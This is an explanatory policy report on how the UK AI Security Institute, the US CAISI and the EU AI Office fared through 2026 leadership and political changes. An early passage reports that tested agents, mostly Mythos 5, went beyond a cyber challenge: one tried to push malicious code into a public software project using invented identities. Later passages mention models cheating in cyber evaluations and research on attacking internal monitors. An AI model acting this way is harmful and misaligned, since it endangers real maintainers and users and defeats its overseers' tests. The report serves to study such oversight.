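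On July 28, the UK institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents the institute was testing had acted against real people and organizations on the open internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

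The institute had run one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents went beyond the task in 10 of those runs. Nine of the 10 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model, and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. The 43 Mythos 5 runs weren't independent, because some later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. The institute also admitted that errors in its instructions had made the challenge seem impossible in some runs, which may have encouraged the agents to go beyond the task.

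The institute's staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, which is a good argument for having a trained team. But the causes of the incident reflected poorly on the institute. It had allowed open internet access so that agents could download the tools they needed. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, and it conceded that it didn't revisit the judgment quickly enough as models improved. Its expertise about older models had gone out of date even though no staff had left. Nobody was using a monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

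Developers made similar mistakes. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) lists Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the companies whose models reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. The institute planned to have METR, a private nonprofit, review its incident too, so by August METR was the outside investigator for both a leading developer and a leading public evaluator.

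The AI Security Institute learned something from the episode that it could reuse. On September 28, its red team published results from simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Three days later, the institute described changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained. In November, OpenAI still gave the institute a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra with cyber safeguards off, so the institute doesn't seem to have lost OpenAI's trust over the incident.

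### Having evaluators and consulting them

Technical skill doesn't seem to explain the contrast between Britain in April and the United States in June. American evaluators had access to Fable's safeguards before the launch and could test the repair afterwards. But Amazon and the other companies called senior officials directly, who were free to act without asking the center for a written opinion. In Britain, the agency that advises organizations on security was already working with the institute, and the two had recently published joint guidance.

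British ministers only had to give advice, with no deadline and no company's product to withdraw, so it would be unfair to conclude that they are better at using evidence. If a rival company had called Downing Street one evening and demanded that the government shut off a model by the next evening, ministers might also have decided before anyone thought of calling the institute.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the evaluators. Much of what the institute recommended in April, such as prompt software updates, strong access controls and good logging, was already standard advice. The NCSC might have repeated it in response to Anthropic's announcement alone. The tests gave officials a reason to believe the announcement and some idea of its limits, but nobody can say how many organizations fixed a weakness as a result. For the same reason, nobody can show that the center's advice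 would have prevented the June controls.

Next time, governments could collect better evidence of how test results affect decisions. Officials could write down what they plan to do before they see a result, then record what they changed after seeing it. After a few years, a finance ministry would have a record of which decisions the evaluators had affected, though most would be unaffected.

The June episode also suggests that the Commerce Department could get more from the US center by requiring the center's written view before restricting a model. The center would have 24 hours to respond, and the secretary could overrule it. If this rule had applied to Fable, it would have delayed the letter by at most a day, and Congress could have asked to see what the evaluators wrote.

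## The US center through changes of political leadership

By June 2026, when officials restricted Anthropic's models with little help from the US center, the center had been working under President Trump for almost 17 months. It still had respected technical staff, and it had more agreements with developers than it had under President Biden. But it had its second director in two months, and White House officials had just told it to stop publishing test reports. The change of president in 2025 did less lasting damage than people had feared. Most of the harm came in 2026, when the center's work had become so important that senior officials fought over it.

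### The change of president in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The center had begun as an offshoot of that order, but revoking the order didn't close it, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. By then the center was a working unit of NIST, and the new administration would have had to decide to close it.

Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, left on February 5, a year after her appointment. Insurance Journal (2025) noted that her exit made the center's direction under Trump uncertain. She had overseen the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which outlasted her tenure, so they evidently didn't depend on her.

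The threat to the staff was more serious. Two weeks after Kelly left, Axios reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs soon, and described the center as "gutted". Fortune cited reports of as many as 500 firings among NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, or about 15%. Probation typically covers the first year or two in a job, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips*, and Ball had pointed out that nearly everyone at the center was on it. A 15% cut to the agency could therefore have removed almost all of the center's staff.

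An older body would be less exposed to a mass firing of probationary employees, but it could still lose much of its staff. In the earlier staff model, people with less than two years' service make up 44% of a steady team at 25% attrition and 64% at 40%. If probation lasted two years, a government that fired all its probationary employees would remove that share of even a long-established team. The most experienced people would keep their jobs, whereas the center had hardly anyone with long service in early 2025.

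The firings don't seem to have emptied the center. The number of staff who lost their jobs isn't public, but that summer the center's testers found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and worked out how to combine them into an attack. A team that had lost all its security researchers in February could hardly have done that by July.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the center its second name and a new purpose. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes his promise that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The center had never had the power to limit anyone, so the statement was mainly a signal to the industry. NIST (2026) gave more detail in a March presentation, which listed focus areas that included spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition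 with China, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only one focus area, the secure deployment of American AI, was close to the original mission.

Much of the testing suited both missions. Evaluators can use the same test of whether a model writes working attacks on software to warn about an American model or to find out how far behind a Chinese one is. The staff didn't have to learn new skills, and officials who cared mostly about China had a reason to keep them. If the center had specialized in a subject like discrimination by AI systems, its staff would probably have had a much harder time fitting into the new mission.

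### Which senior people stayed

In 2024, Biden's commerce secretary named Paul Christiano the center's head of AI safety, Adam Russell its chief vision officer, and Mara Campbell its acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, according to NIST. By March 2026, Andrew Kane was chief of staff. Of the three 2024 appointees, Christiano has the best-documented later career, and he was the one the testing program most needed to keep. His job, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, was to design and conduct tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities that matter for national security.

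He stayed for more than two years, most of it under Trump. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still described him as head of AI safety and reported that the center was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee. The foundation described him as a senior technical adviser at the center who would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) put his government service in the past tense, so it's unclear whether he had left. Whether he had left hardly matters for the center's testing, because an adviser who takes no part in evaluations can't do the work the center hired him to do.

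Christiano was right to recuse himself, because nobody should test a company's rivals while helping to govern the company. His timing also makes a political explanation less likely, since someone who couldn't work under the new administration would probably have left in 2025. His statement on joining the board was about how hard and urgent AI safety had become.

Much less is known about the rest of the staff. Transformer reported that the UK institute had more than three times as many people as the center. If that compares the technical teams, the center had roughly 30 technical staff in July 2026, well over double the dozen or so it had in 2024. Growth on that scale would fit the vacancies NIST advertised over the winter and the center's finances. Transformer reported a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, on top of the center's ordinary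 $10 million budget.

People had left the center by November, though the Associated Press (AP) report carried by ABC News didn't give a number. The two former officials who spoke to the AP asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for people still at the center. Researchers with offers from developers are unlikely to stay long in a workplace like that.

### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as the center's director on Monday, April 20, 2026, and was gone by Thursday. The Washington Post reported that the White House had pushed him out because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration (quoted in Slashdot, *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days*, 2026). MeriTalk, also citing the Post, wrote that the White House acted after realizing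 where he had worked. Burns's career was public knowledge, so if that is right, the Commerce Department had chosen him without checking that the White House would accept him.

The department gave a different account. Mitchell reported that Burns was still in the onboarding process when the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

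These accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had really begun the job. The department didn't give a reason, so the accounts don't conflict on that point. The Post's explanation relies on anonymous sources, but unlike the department's version, it explains why the change happened so quickly.

Twelve days after Burns left, the department confirmed that its testing agreement with Anthropic was still in force. The administration was willing to test Anthropic's models but not to let a former Anthropic researcher run the tests. Christiano's past work at OpenAI hadn't disqualified him, so officials seem to have objected to Anthropic and not to industry experience in general. That is still a problem for recruitment, because a researcher who joins a developer can't know whether it will be out of favor in a few years.

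Fall resigned on July 20, after three months in the job. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. There may have been a private understanding that Fall would serve briefly, but in April the department's spokesman had told Mitchell that Fall would be "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, which reads like the announcement of a permanent appointment. Khanna cited public reporting that the White House had ousted Fall as well, and asked Lutnick for the justification.

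Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, then became the center's acting director. He had led NIST for less than three weeks and kept that job. Axios reported that the department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later, the center still had no permanent head, according to ABC News.

The center's testers could work without a permanent director for a while. Three days after Fall resigned, the center and the UK institute released their joint findings on Kimi K3. The vacancy probably does more damage in meetings, where someone has to argue for the center's role against the Treasury and the NSA. An acting director who also runs an agency of 3,400 people has little time for that.

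### The agreements outlasted the people who signed them

The center had testing agreements with two developers when Trump took office and with five by May 2026. It announced the newest agreements that month but removed the announcement from its website by the end of the week. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found that the link led to an error message and later to the center's home page. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House answered Reuters' request for an explanation. Lawfare, citing The Washington Post, attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House and described a conflict between the department and national security officials.

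The deletion doesn't seem to have ended any of the agreements. Two sources told Transformer in July that the center was still testing frontier models as it always had. The Kimi K3 evaluation that month compared the Chinese model with closed American models whose safeguards had been switched off, which requires the developers' help. The center ran that evaluation jointly with the UK institute, though, so some of the American models may have been available through the institute's access.

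Other partnerships lasted too. The company Scale and the center announced a research agreement in February 2025, the month when Kelly left and NIST's staff expected mass firings. Twenty months and two name changes later, the agreement produced the DualChem chemistry benchmark. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government chose the subject. Experts wrote 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models were right about half the time, and usually answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dangerous. Before the summer, according to NIST, the center had also signed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined and an understanding with the General Services Administration about evaluating AI that the government buys.

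The center's agreements with AI companies were easy to keep because hardly anyone had a reason to end them. They cost the government little, and the companies could leave at any time. After Mythos, even officials who disliked regulation wanted to know what the next model could do. The center can lose a director much more easily, because one powerful person's objection may be enough.

### What the center stopped publishing

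On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the new executive order on frontier models. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

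A careless report could help an attacker, but the American center could have left out how to repeat the attacks, as the UK institute did when it published its Mythos results in April. The official reason also stopped applying at the start of August, when officials finished the framework required by the order, yet the center had not resumed its reports on American models by November.

Members of both parties objected. Within three weeks of the instruction, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He argued that publication helped other researchers and wanted the center and the NSA to work together (Office of Senator Budd). On August 4, five Democratic senators complained more broadly about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for judging a model's risk (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration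 On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In his letter of August 13, Khanna gave Lutnick until September 1 to reply.

The halt was narrower than these complaints suggest. On July 17, more than a month after the instruction, the center released its findings on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about six months older. It also reports that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American comparison models' safeguards did.

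The Kimi K3 findings followed on July 23, a week after Moonshot released the model and before anyone could download it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The simulated network was British, so it is hard to tell how much of the work the American team did.

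One of the two kinds of finding missing that summer was on content manipulation by Chinese models. In his AI Action Plan, Trump had directed the center to study whether such models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate", so the halt on this subject contradicted his stated policy.

Full reports on American models were already rare before the June instruction. NIST's list of the center's publications includes two joint pre-release tests with Britain, both from 2024, but no later evaluation of an American model up to May 2026. In between, the center published evaluations of DeepSeek and a good deal of technical guidance, including papers on statistics and on monitoring AI after release. The June instruction may therefore have mattered most for reports that never appeared, such as an American counterpart to the British report on Mythos.

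The pattern also limits what readers can learn from the published reports. These show where a Chinese model's safeguards fail, but they include American results only as comparisons, and the agency that chooses those comparisons has a mission that includes promoting American AI. The comparisons may be fair, but outsiders have no good way to check without full reports on both countries' models.

### Closer to the White House

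On October 12, 2026, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, according to Reuters, Lutnick had invited the two men to manage the center jointly with his department. A White House official said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

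In November, ABC News said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, a looser arrangement than the October plan. This may be the same plan at an earlier or weaker stage. Neither story shows that anyone had changed offices.

Supporters of the move think it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Their best example is June 2026. Transformer reported that Fall had been briefed on the capabilities of Anthropic's model and that his staff seemed to have tested it days before it went offline, yet their work had little influence on the outcome. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, after the decision. The people taking calls from Amazon might have asked one of the center's evaluators how dangerous the jailbreak was if the evaluator had worked a few doors away.

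Critics worry that political staff will influence decisions about cybersecurity or biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts who would serve the public. An informal reporting line is a particular problem because it may leave no written order for Congress to request and no record of who asked to change a finding.

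The critics have the stronger argument about independence, but the center had lost much of its independence before October. White House officials reportedly removed Burns in April, objected to the web page in May and halted the reports in June, while the center was still formally under the Commerce Department. These events suggest that keeping the center there would have preserved its formal position but given it little protection. The department isn't neutral either, since its main purpose is to promote economic growth.

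The promise of influence looks weak too, because it depends on who is in charge at the White House. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross had clashed with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, had been receptive to Bessent's worries about Mythos. In early October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, which put another senior official in charge of coordinating AI policy. Cairncross lost his job on November 19, which DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say*, called a firing. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, named the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, as his acting replacement.

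One of the two officials who were supposed to give the center more influence had therefore left less than six weeks after the plan became public. He was also among those who had stopped the center's reports, so his departure gave the White House an easy opportunity to let them resume. On November 24, the center's page showed no sign that they had. Its only news item was the July report on GLM-5.2, but the page is an unreliable record because it also omitted the later work on Kimi K3.

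An increase in the center's funding would be stronger evidence for the optimistic reading. But the only known addition, the modernization loan, predates the move, and Congress, not the White House, would have to raise the annual budget.

### What lasted, asset by asset

| | January 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | 2 developers | 5 developers |
| Technical staff | About a dozen in 2024 | Perhaps 30 in July, followed by departures |
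| Director | Elizabeth Kelly | NIST's director, acting |
| Reports on American models | 2 joint reports in 2024 | No new ones listed |
| Reporting line | Commerce Department | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House |

The agreements fared best. They survived a new president, a new mission and the government's dispute with Anthropic, and the number of developers with agreements more than doubled. Staffing held up better than there was reason to expect in February 2025, though the center lost its best-known evaluator to a recusal in September 2026, along with an unknown number of others. Leadership and publication fared worst, and the center became less independent as a result. This is mixed evidence for the argument that capacity outlasts test results. Two of the three assets survived the change of president, but the public received less and less evidence of whether they still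 worked.

The agreements would be of little use without experienced staff. Suppose that each new model has ten serious flaws, of which an experienced team finds six and an inexperienced team finds two. The experienced team would find 12 flaws by testing one model from each of two developers, while the inexperienced team would find ten by testing one from each of five. In this hypothetical case, a government with the inexperienced team would have more than twice as many agreements but learn less.

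Some evidence from 2026 points in that direction. Transformer reported that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found but none that the American center found. A year earlier, both companies had publicly credited the center with important findings. The center may have become worse at finding flaws, or the companies may have left its work out because it was classified or because officials wanted less publicity. Outsiders can't tell which, because the center's own reports have stopped.

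A weak test can also be worse than none, if a developer's customers assume that the government's examination was thorough.

The center could do more with staff alone than with agreements alone. It could test GLM-5.2 because anyone can download it, and if every developer withdrew, its staff could still examine American models on release day as ordinary customers. They would be late and would have to work around the safeguards, but they would know what to look for. Agreements without staff would mainly benefit a later administration, which could skip some of the negotiation. That administration would still have to find and train evaluators, and in the meantime developers might reasonably wonder what they would get from sharing their models.

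## The UK institute under three prime ministers

British politicians have treated their institute more gently than American politicians have treated the center. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it, and the Labour governments of Keir Starmer, from July 2024, and Andy Burnham, from July 2026, kept it and gave it more money. There is no sign that either stopped it from publishing. But the institute has never faced a government that disliked its purpose, since only the first handover changed the governing party, and Labour had promised more oversight of AI.

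| | Sunak, to July 2024 | Starmer, to July 2026 | Burnham, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government money | £100 million at the start | £360 million in total by May 2026 | £120 million more |
| Technical staff | More than 30 in May 2024 | About 100 | No new count |
| Director | Oliver Ilott | Ilott, then Adam Beaumont | Beaumont, then Henry de Zoete |
| Parent department | Science, Innovation and Technology | Science, Innovation and Technology | Cabinet Office |
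| Early access to models | Partial | Memoranda with three developers | Interrupted for 17 days, then restored |

### Labour keeps a Conservative project

The institute began as something close to a personal project of Sunak's. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, from ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' new jobs, describes him as the driving force behind the Bletchley summit, where he launched the institute. Henry de Zoete, his AI adviser until July 2024, led the work to set it up, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. At the election that month, the institute was eight months old and had published its first test results only in May.

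Labour kept Sunak's voluntary institute but did not pass the AI law it had promised. Its 2024 manifesto, quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, committed the party to binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Asked in a parliamentary question in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and made no commitment about the institute (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Six months later, a speaker in the House of Lords praised the institute but complained that the government had stalled on its promise (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026)).

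The institute grew quickly under Starmer. Its technical staff roughly tripled, and The New York Times put the government's total backing at £360 million by May 2026, though that may include money Sunak had already promised. The institute's access to models also improved. Just before the 2024 election, OpenAI and Meta were reportedly not sharing models before release. In June 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, a minister told the Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations given access to both Mythos and Fable before their release.

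The institute also kept publishing after the change of party. In December 2025, it released its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of testing, including work done under Sunak. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the main findings were that safeguards were getting better but testers could still bypass them in every system they had examined.

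The biggest leadership turnover under Starmer came in the second half of 2025, without an election. Ilott, the institute's founding director, left to run AI policy in the ministry, and the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists overseeing the institute among his new responsibilities. Beaumont replaced him, and Jade Leung took on her second job in Downing Street. Transformer reported that a reshuffle replaced the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, with Liz Kendall and made Kanishka Narayan the minister responsible for the institute. Despite these changes, the institute published its Mythos results in six days the following April.

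### The 2025 change of name and its critics

Before he left, Kyle renamed the institute and narrowed its work. Kyle (2025) explained the changes in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He added a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed.

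Dropping bias was a real change, because the founding paper had listed it among the effects on society that the institute would study. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* had also given tools for finding bias in training data as an example of the institute's future work. But the institute kept some of its research on society. In 2025, it published a study showing that chatbots can shift people's political opinions, and in 2026 it still listed manipulation among serious risks.

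Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the change. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". It pointed out that safety means preventing harm in general, whereas security usually implies an attacker. On that reading, the institute might neglect a model that causes harm without anyone misusing it. That hasn't happened. Kyle acknowledged in his letter that risks might come from the models themselves, and the institute's later research is better evidence. It was still studying safety in the old sense in October 2026, 20 months after the word was removed from its name, when its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examined why Mythos 5 had exceeded its instructions and attacked a real software project during a test.

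Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to the new emphasis on defense. The UK institute was working with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory while AI companies were selling models for military use. She feared that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would clear these models before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The UK institute's founding paper rules out calling any system safe, which answers part of her criticism. But its testers depend on developers for early access, so they can't be as separate from industry as she wanted.

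The complaint about wider harms looks stronger now than it did in 2025. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights described sexualized deepfakes, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The committee credited the government with reducing some national security risks, but found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. Kyle had promised that his department would deal with bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The department has since been abolished, and the government's fact sheet on the abolition doesn't list a body to take over either one.

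### Burnham moves the institute to the center of government

Shortly before Burnham became prime minister, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself and wanted to fit it into their plans for decentralization and public services. The team also thought the government was getting a lot right on AI, which gave them little reason to change the institute.

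On his first day, the new prime minister scrapped the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, and a press release two days later placed it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Kendall left the government, but Narayan, the minister who knew the institute best, stayed and gained influence by attending Cabinet.

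The move also put the institute in the same office as an AI Taskforce, which the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced with a remit to increase growth and spread AI through public services. Narayan also leads the taskforce, so a finding that slowed the adoption of a popular model would create difficulties for the institute's own minister. The American center faces a similar conflict inside the Commerce Department.

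The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the reorganization a mistake because three departments would now have to coordinate work that one had done. It also noted that the Government Digital Service had struggled to drive digital transformation from the Cabinet Office. The warning is reasonable for technology policy in general, but the UK's AI institute needs much less cooperation from other ministries to test a model.

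The AI Security Institute's researchers kept publishing through the upheaval. The institute reported on July 21 that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and it released its findings on Kimi K3 two days later. At the end of November, the web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still described the institute as part of the abolished department.

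Being closer to the prime minister didn't protect the institute's access to models. Six weeks after the move, Anthropic skipped the institute's pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American developers. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the matter in the Commons. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help reduce them, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A longer interruption began later that month and ended when Washington dropped its request.

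### New leaders and more money

De Zoete's return shows how little party loyalty has mattered. He had advised Michael Gove, a Conservative minister, and was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. In March 2026, Starmer's government gave him a part-time civil service post as an adviser on AI and investment, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). By August, he was running the institute he had helped Sunak create.

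Nate Burnikell, who became chief strategy officer at the same time, provides more continuity. He was head of safety in the original taskforce in 2023 and later led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. The institute now describes both men as directors.

The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced on September 23 that Leung would become vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. She would give up her full-time roles as chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of the month, for personal reasons, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The announcement named no successor in either job. Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on the institute's strategy for two years, was also leaving to run the Cooperative AI Foundation. Irving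 was going too, so the institute was losing much of its senior team within a few months, during its worst dispute over access. The early test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November suggests that the institute's working relationship with OpenAI didn't depend on any of them.

HM Treasury didn't say how many years the £120 million it added in October would cover, although the same announcement gave an annual figure of £10 million for research on how AI will affect jobs. Spread over three years, the £120 million would add £40 million a year, or 61%, to the institute's £66 million a year. Over five years, it would add £24 million a year, or 36%. Either would be a large increase, but the institute can't plan its hiring properly without knowing which it will get.

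### The letter of November 29

Byrne's transcript of the next day's committee hearing gives the two passages that Burnham read out from De Zoete and Burnikell's four-page letter to him. In the first, the directors warn that capabilities are advancing rapidly and that companies are using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this is speeding up development. They say it is highly uncertain how far this process will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. In the second, they say they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

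The Straits Times made the letter sound slightly more definite by attributing to it the view that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, those words come after the quotation and are Burnham's own.

Neither passage asks for money or new powers. Burnham made the requests himself, in four principles that he wants other countries to adopt at the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027:

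1. People must be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies.
4. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gave the institute the additional tasks of publishing details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami and offering its expertise to other countries. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

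The episode is good evidence that the institute can reach the prime minister, but weaker evidence that it changes his mind. The letter supported a policy Burnham already wanted. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he asked the institute to publish the letter. A letter that embarrassed him would be a better test of the institute's independence.

### Why has the institute survived?

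Support from both main parties is the obvious explanation for the institute's survival. Burnham credited Sunak with founding it and called it "a global asset", and Labour was willing to hire one of Sunak's closest advisers to run it. But supporting the institute has been politically easy. It has no powers over companies, so no party has had to defend it against an industry that wanted it gone. Politicians also tend to praise whatever is working, so some of the support may be a result of the institute's success.

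The UK institute's advantage over the American center came mostly from money and fast hiring rather than from a head start. Ian Hogarth began work on the taskforce in June 2023, 13 months before the change of government, while the American center had 14 months before Trump's return. In that time, Britain hired more than twice as many technical staff. Exemptions from ordinary recruitment rules helped the institute grow, but they couldn't stop a minister from closing it. Temporary contracts might even have made closure easier, because a government could let them expire.

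The institute's visible results explain its survival in 2026 much better than in 2024. In April 2026, Kendall told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from the institute after its Mythos tests, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Closing it three months later would have looked foolish. It had published much less when Starmer took office, so its reputation can't have protected it as much then.

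Senior sponsors may have helped the institute through both handovers. After Sunak lost office, Matt Clifford, who had organized the Bletchley summit for him, went on to advise Starmer. Narayan played a similar role when Burnham arrived. This explanation is hard to test because an institute that is already important attracts sponsors.

British transitions are milder, which is probably the best explanation for why the institute kept its staff. British civil servants normally keep their jobs when the government changes, and the institute's researchers faced nothing like the dismissals threatened at NIST in 2025. But this poorly explains why the institute itself survived, since Burnham abolished its entire parent department in a day.

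The institute was likely to survive under all these explanations, so its survival is weak evidence for choosing between them. Suppose its chance of surviving each handover was 90% under one explanation and 80% under another. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should put the first at only 53% after one survival and 56% after two. A closure at the first handover would have been much stronger evidence, making the second explanation twice as likely as the first.

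The American case can't settle the question either, because the center had less money, fewer staff and a more hostile transition all at once. Critics of the center's proposed move to the White House feared political interference, but the British institute moved just as close to its head of government and went on publishing. An evaluator's place in government may therefore matter less than whether the politicians in charge want the public to see its findings, as Burnham has so far.

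### Doubts about an institute without powers

By autumn 2026, the main criticism in Britain was that the institute's job had outgrown its authority. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan (2026) told another committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit to any of them.

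That second committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, questioned the institute, four leading developers and former employees of two of them in October, and reported in November. The parties already agreed that the institute should exist, and their members on this committee now agreed that it wasn't enough. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of a power to stop dangerous systems.

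The critics have a good case because the task has changed. Sunak's government wanted to avoid being surprised by new models, and a team that tests models with developers' consent can help a great deal with that. Burnham wants independent experts to verify that developers are managing the risks. His advisers worry most about AI that builds better AI. That danger would arise inside a company long before it had a model ready for release, so even perfect pre-deployment access could come too late.

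The institute has begun to work on this earlier stage. In July 2026, it published early lessons from attacking the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally. It can test these systems only at companies that give it access, and the companies with the weakest monitoring have the least reason to do so.

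## What legal status and budget do for durability

Neither the US center nor the UK institute has statutory footing, meaning that its existence or powers come from legislation and a president or minister can't remove them alone. Congress funds the center but has never formally authorized it, as FedScoop noted. British ministers created their institute inside a department that a later prime minister abolished in a day. Legislators could give either body a basis in law, longer-term budgets, protected posts or a right to examine models. The EU has a right to examine models but has struggled to hire people to do so. An earlier American office closed when Congress stopped funding it, even though it had a basis in law.

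### What the EU can demand from developers

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act. The act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that escalate in sequence:

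1. Under Article 91, the office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on a model.
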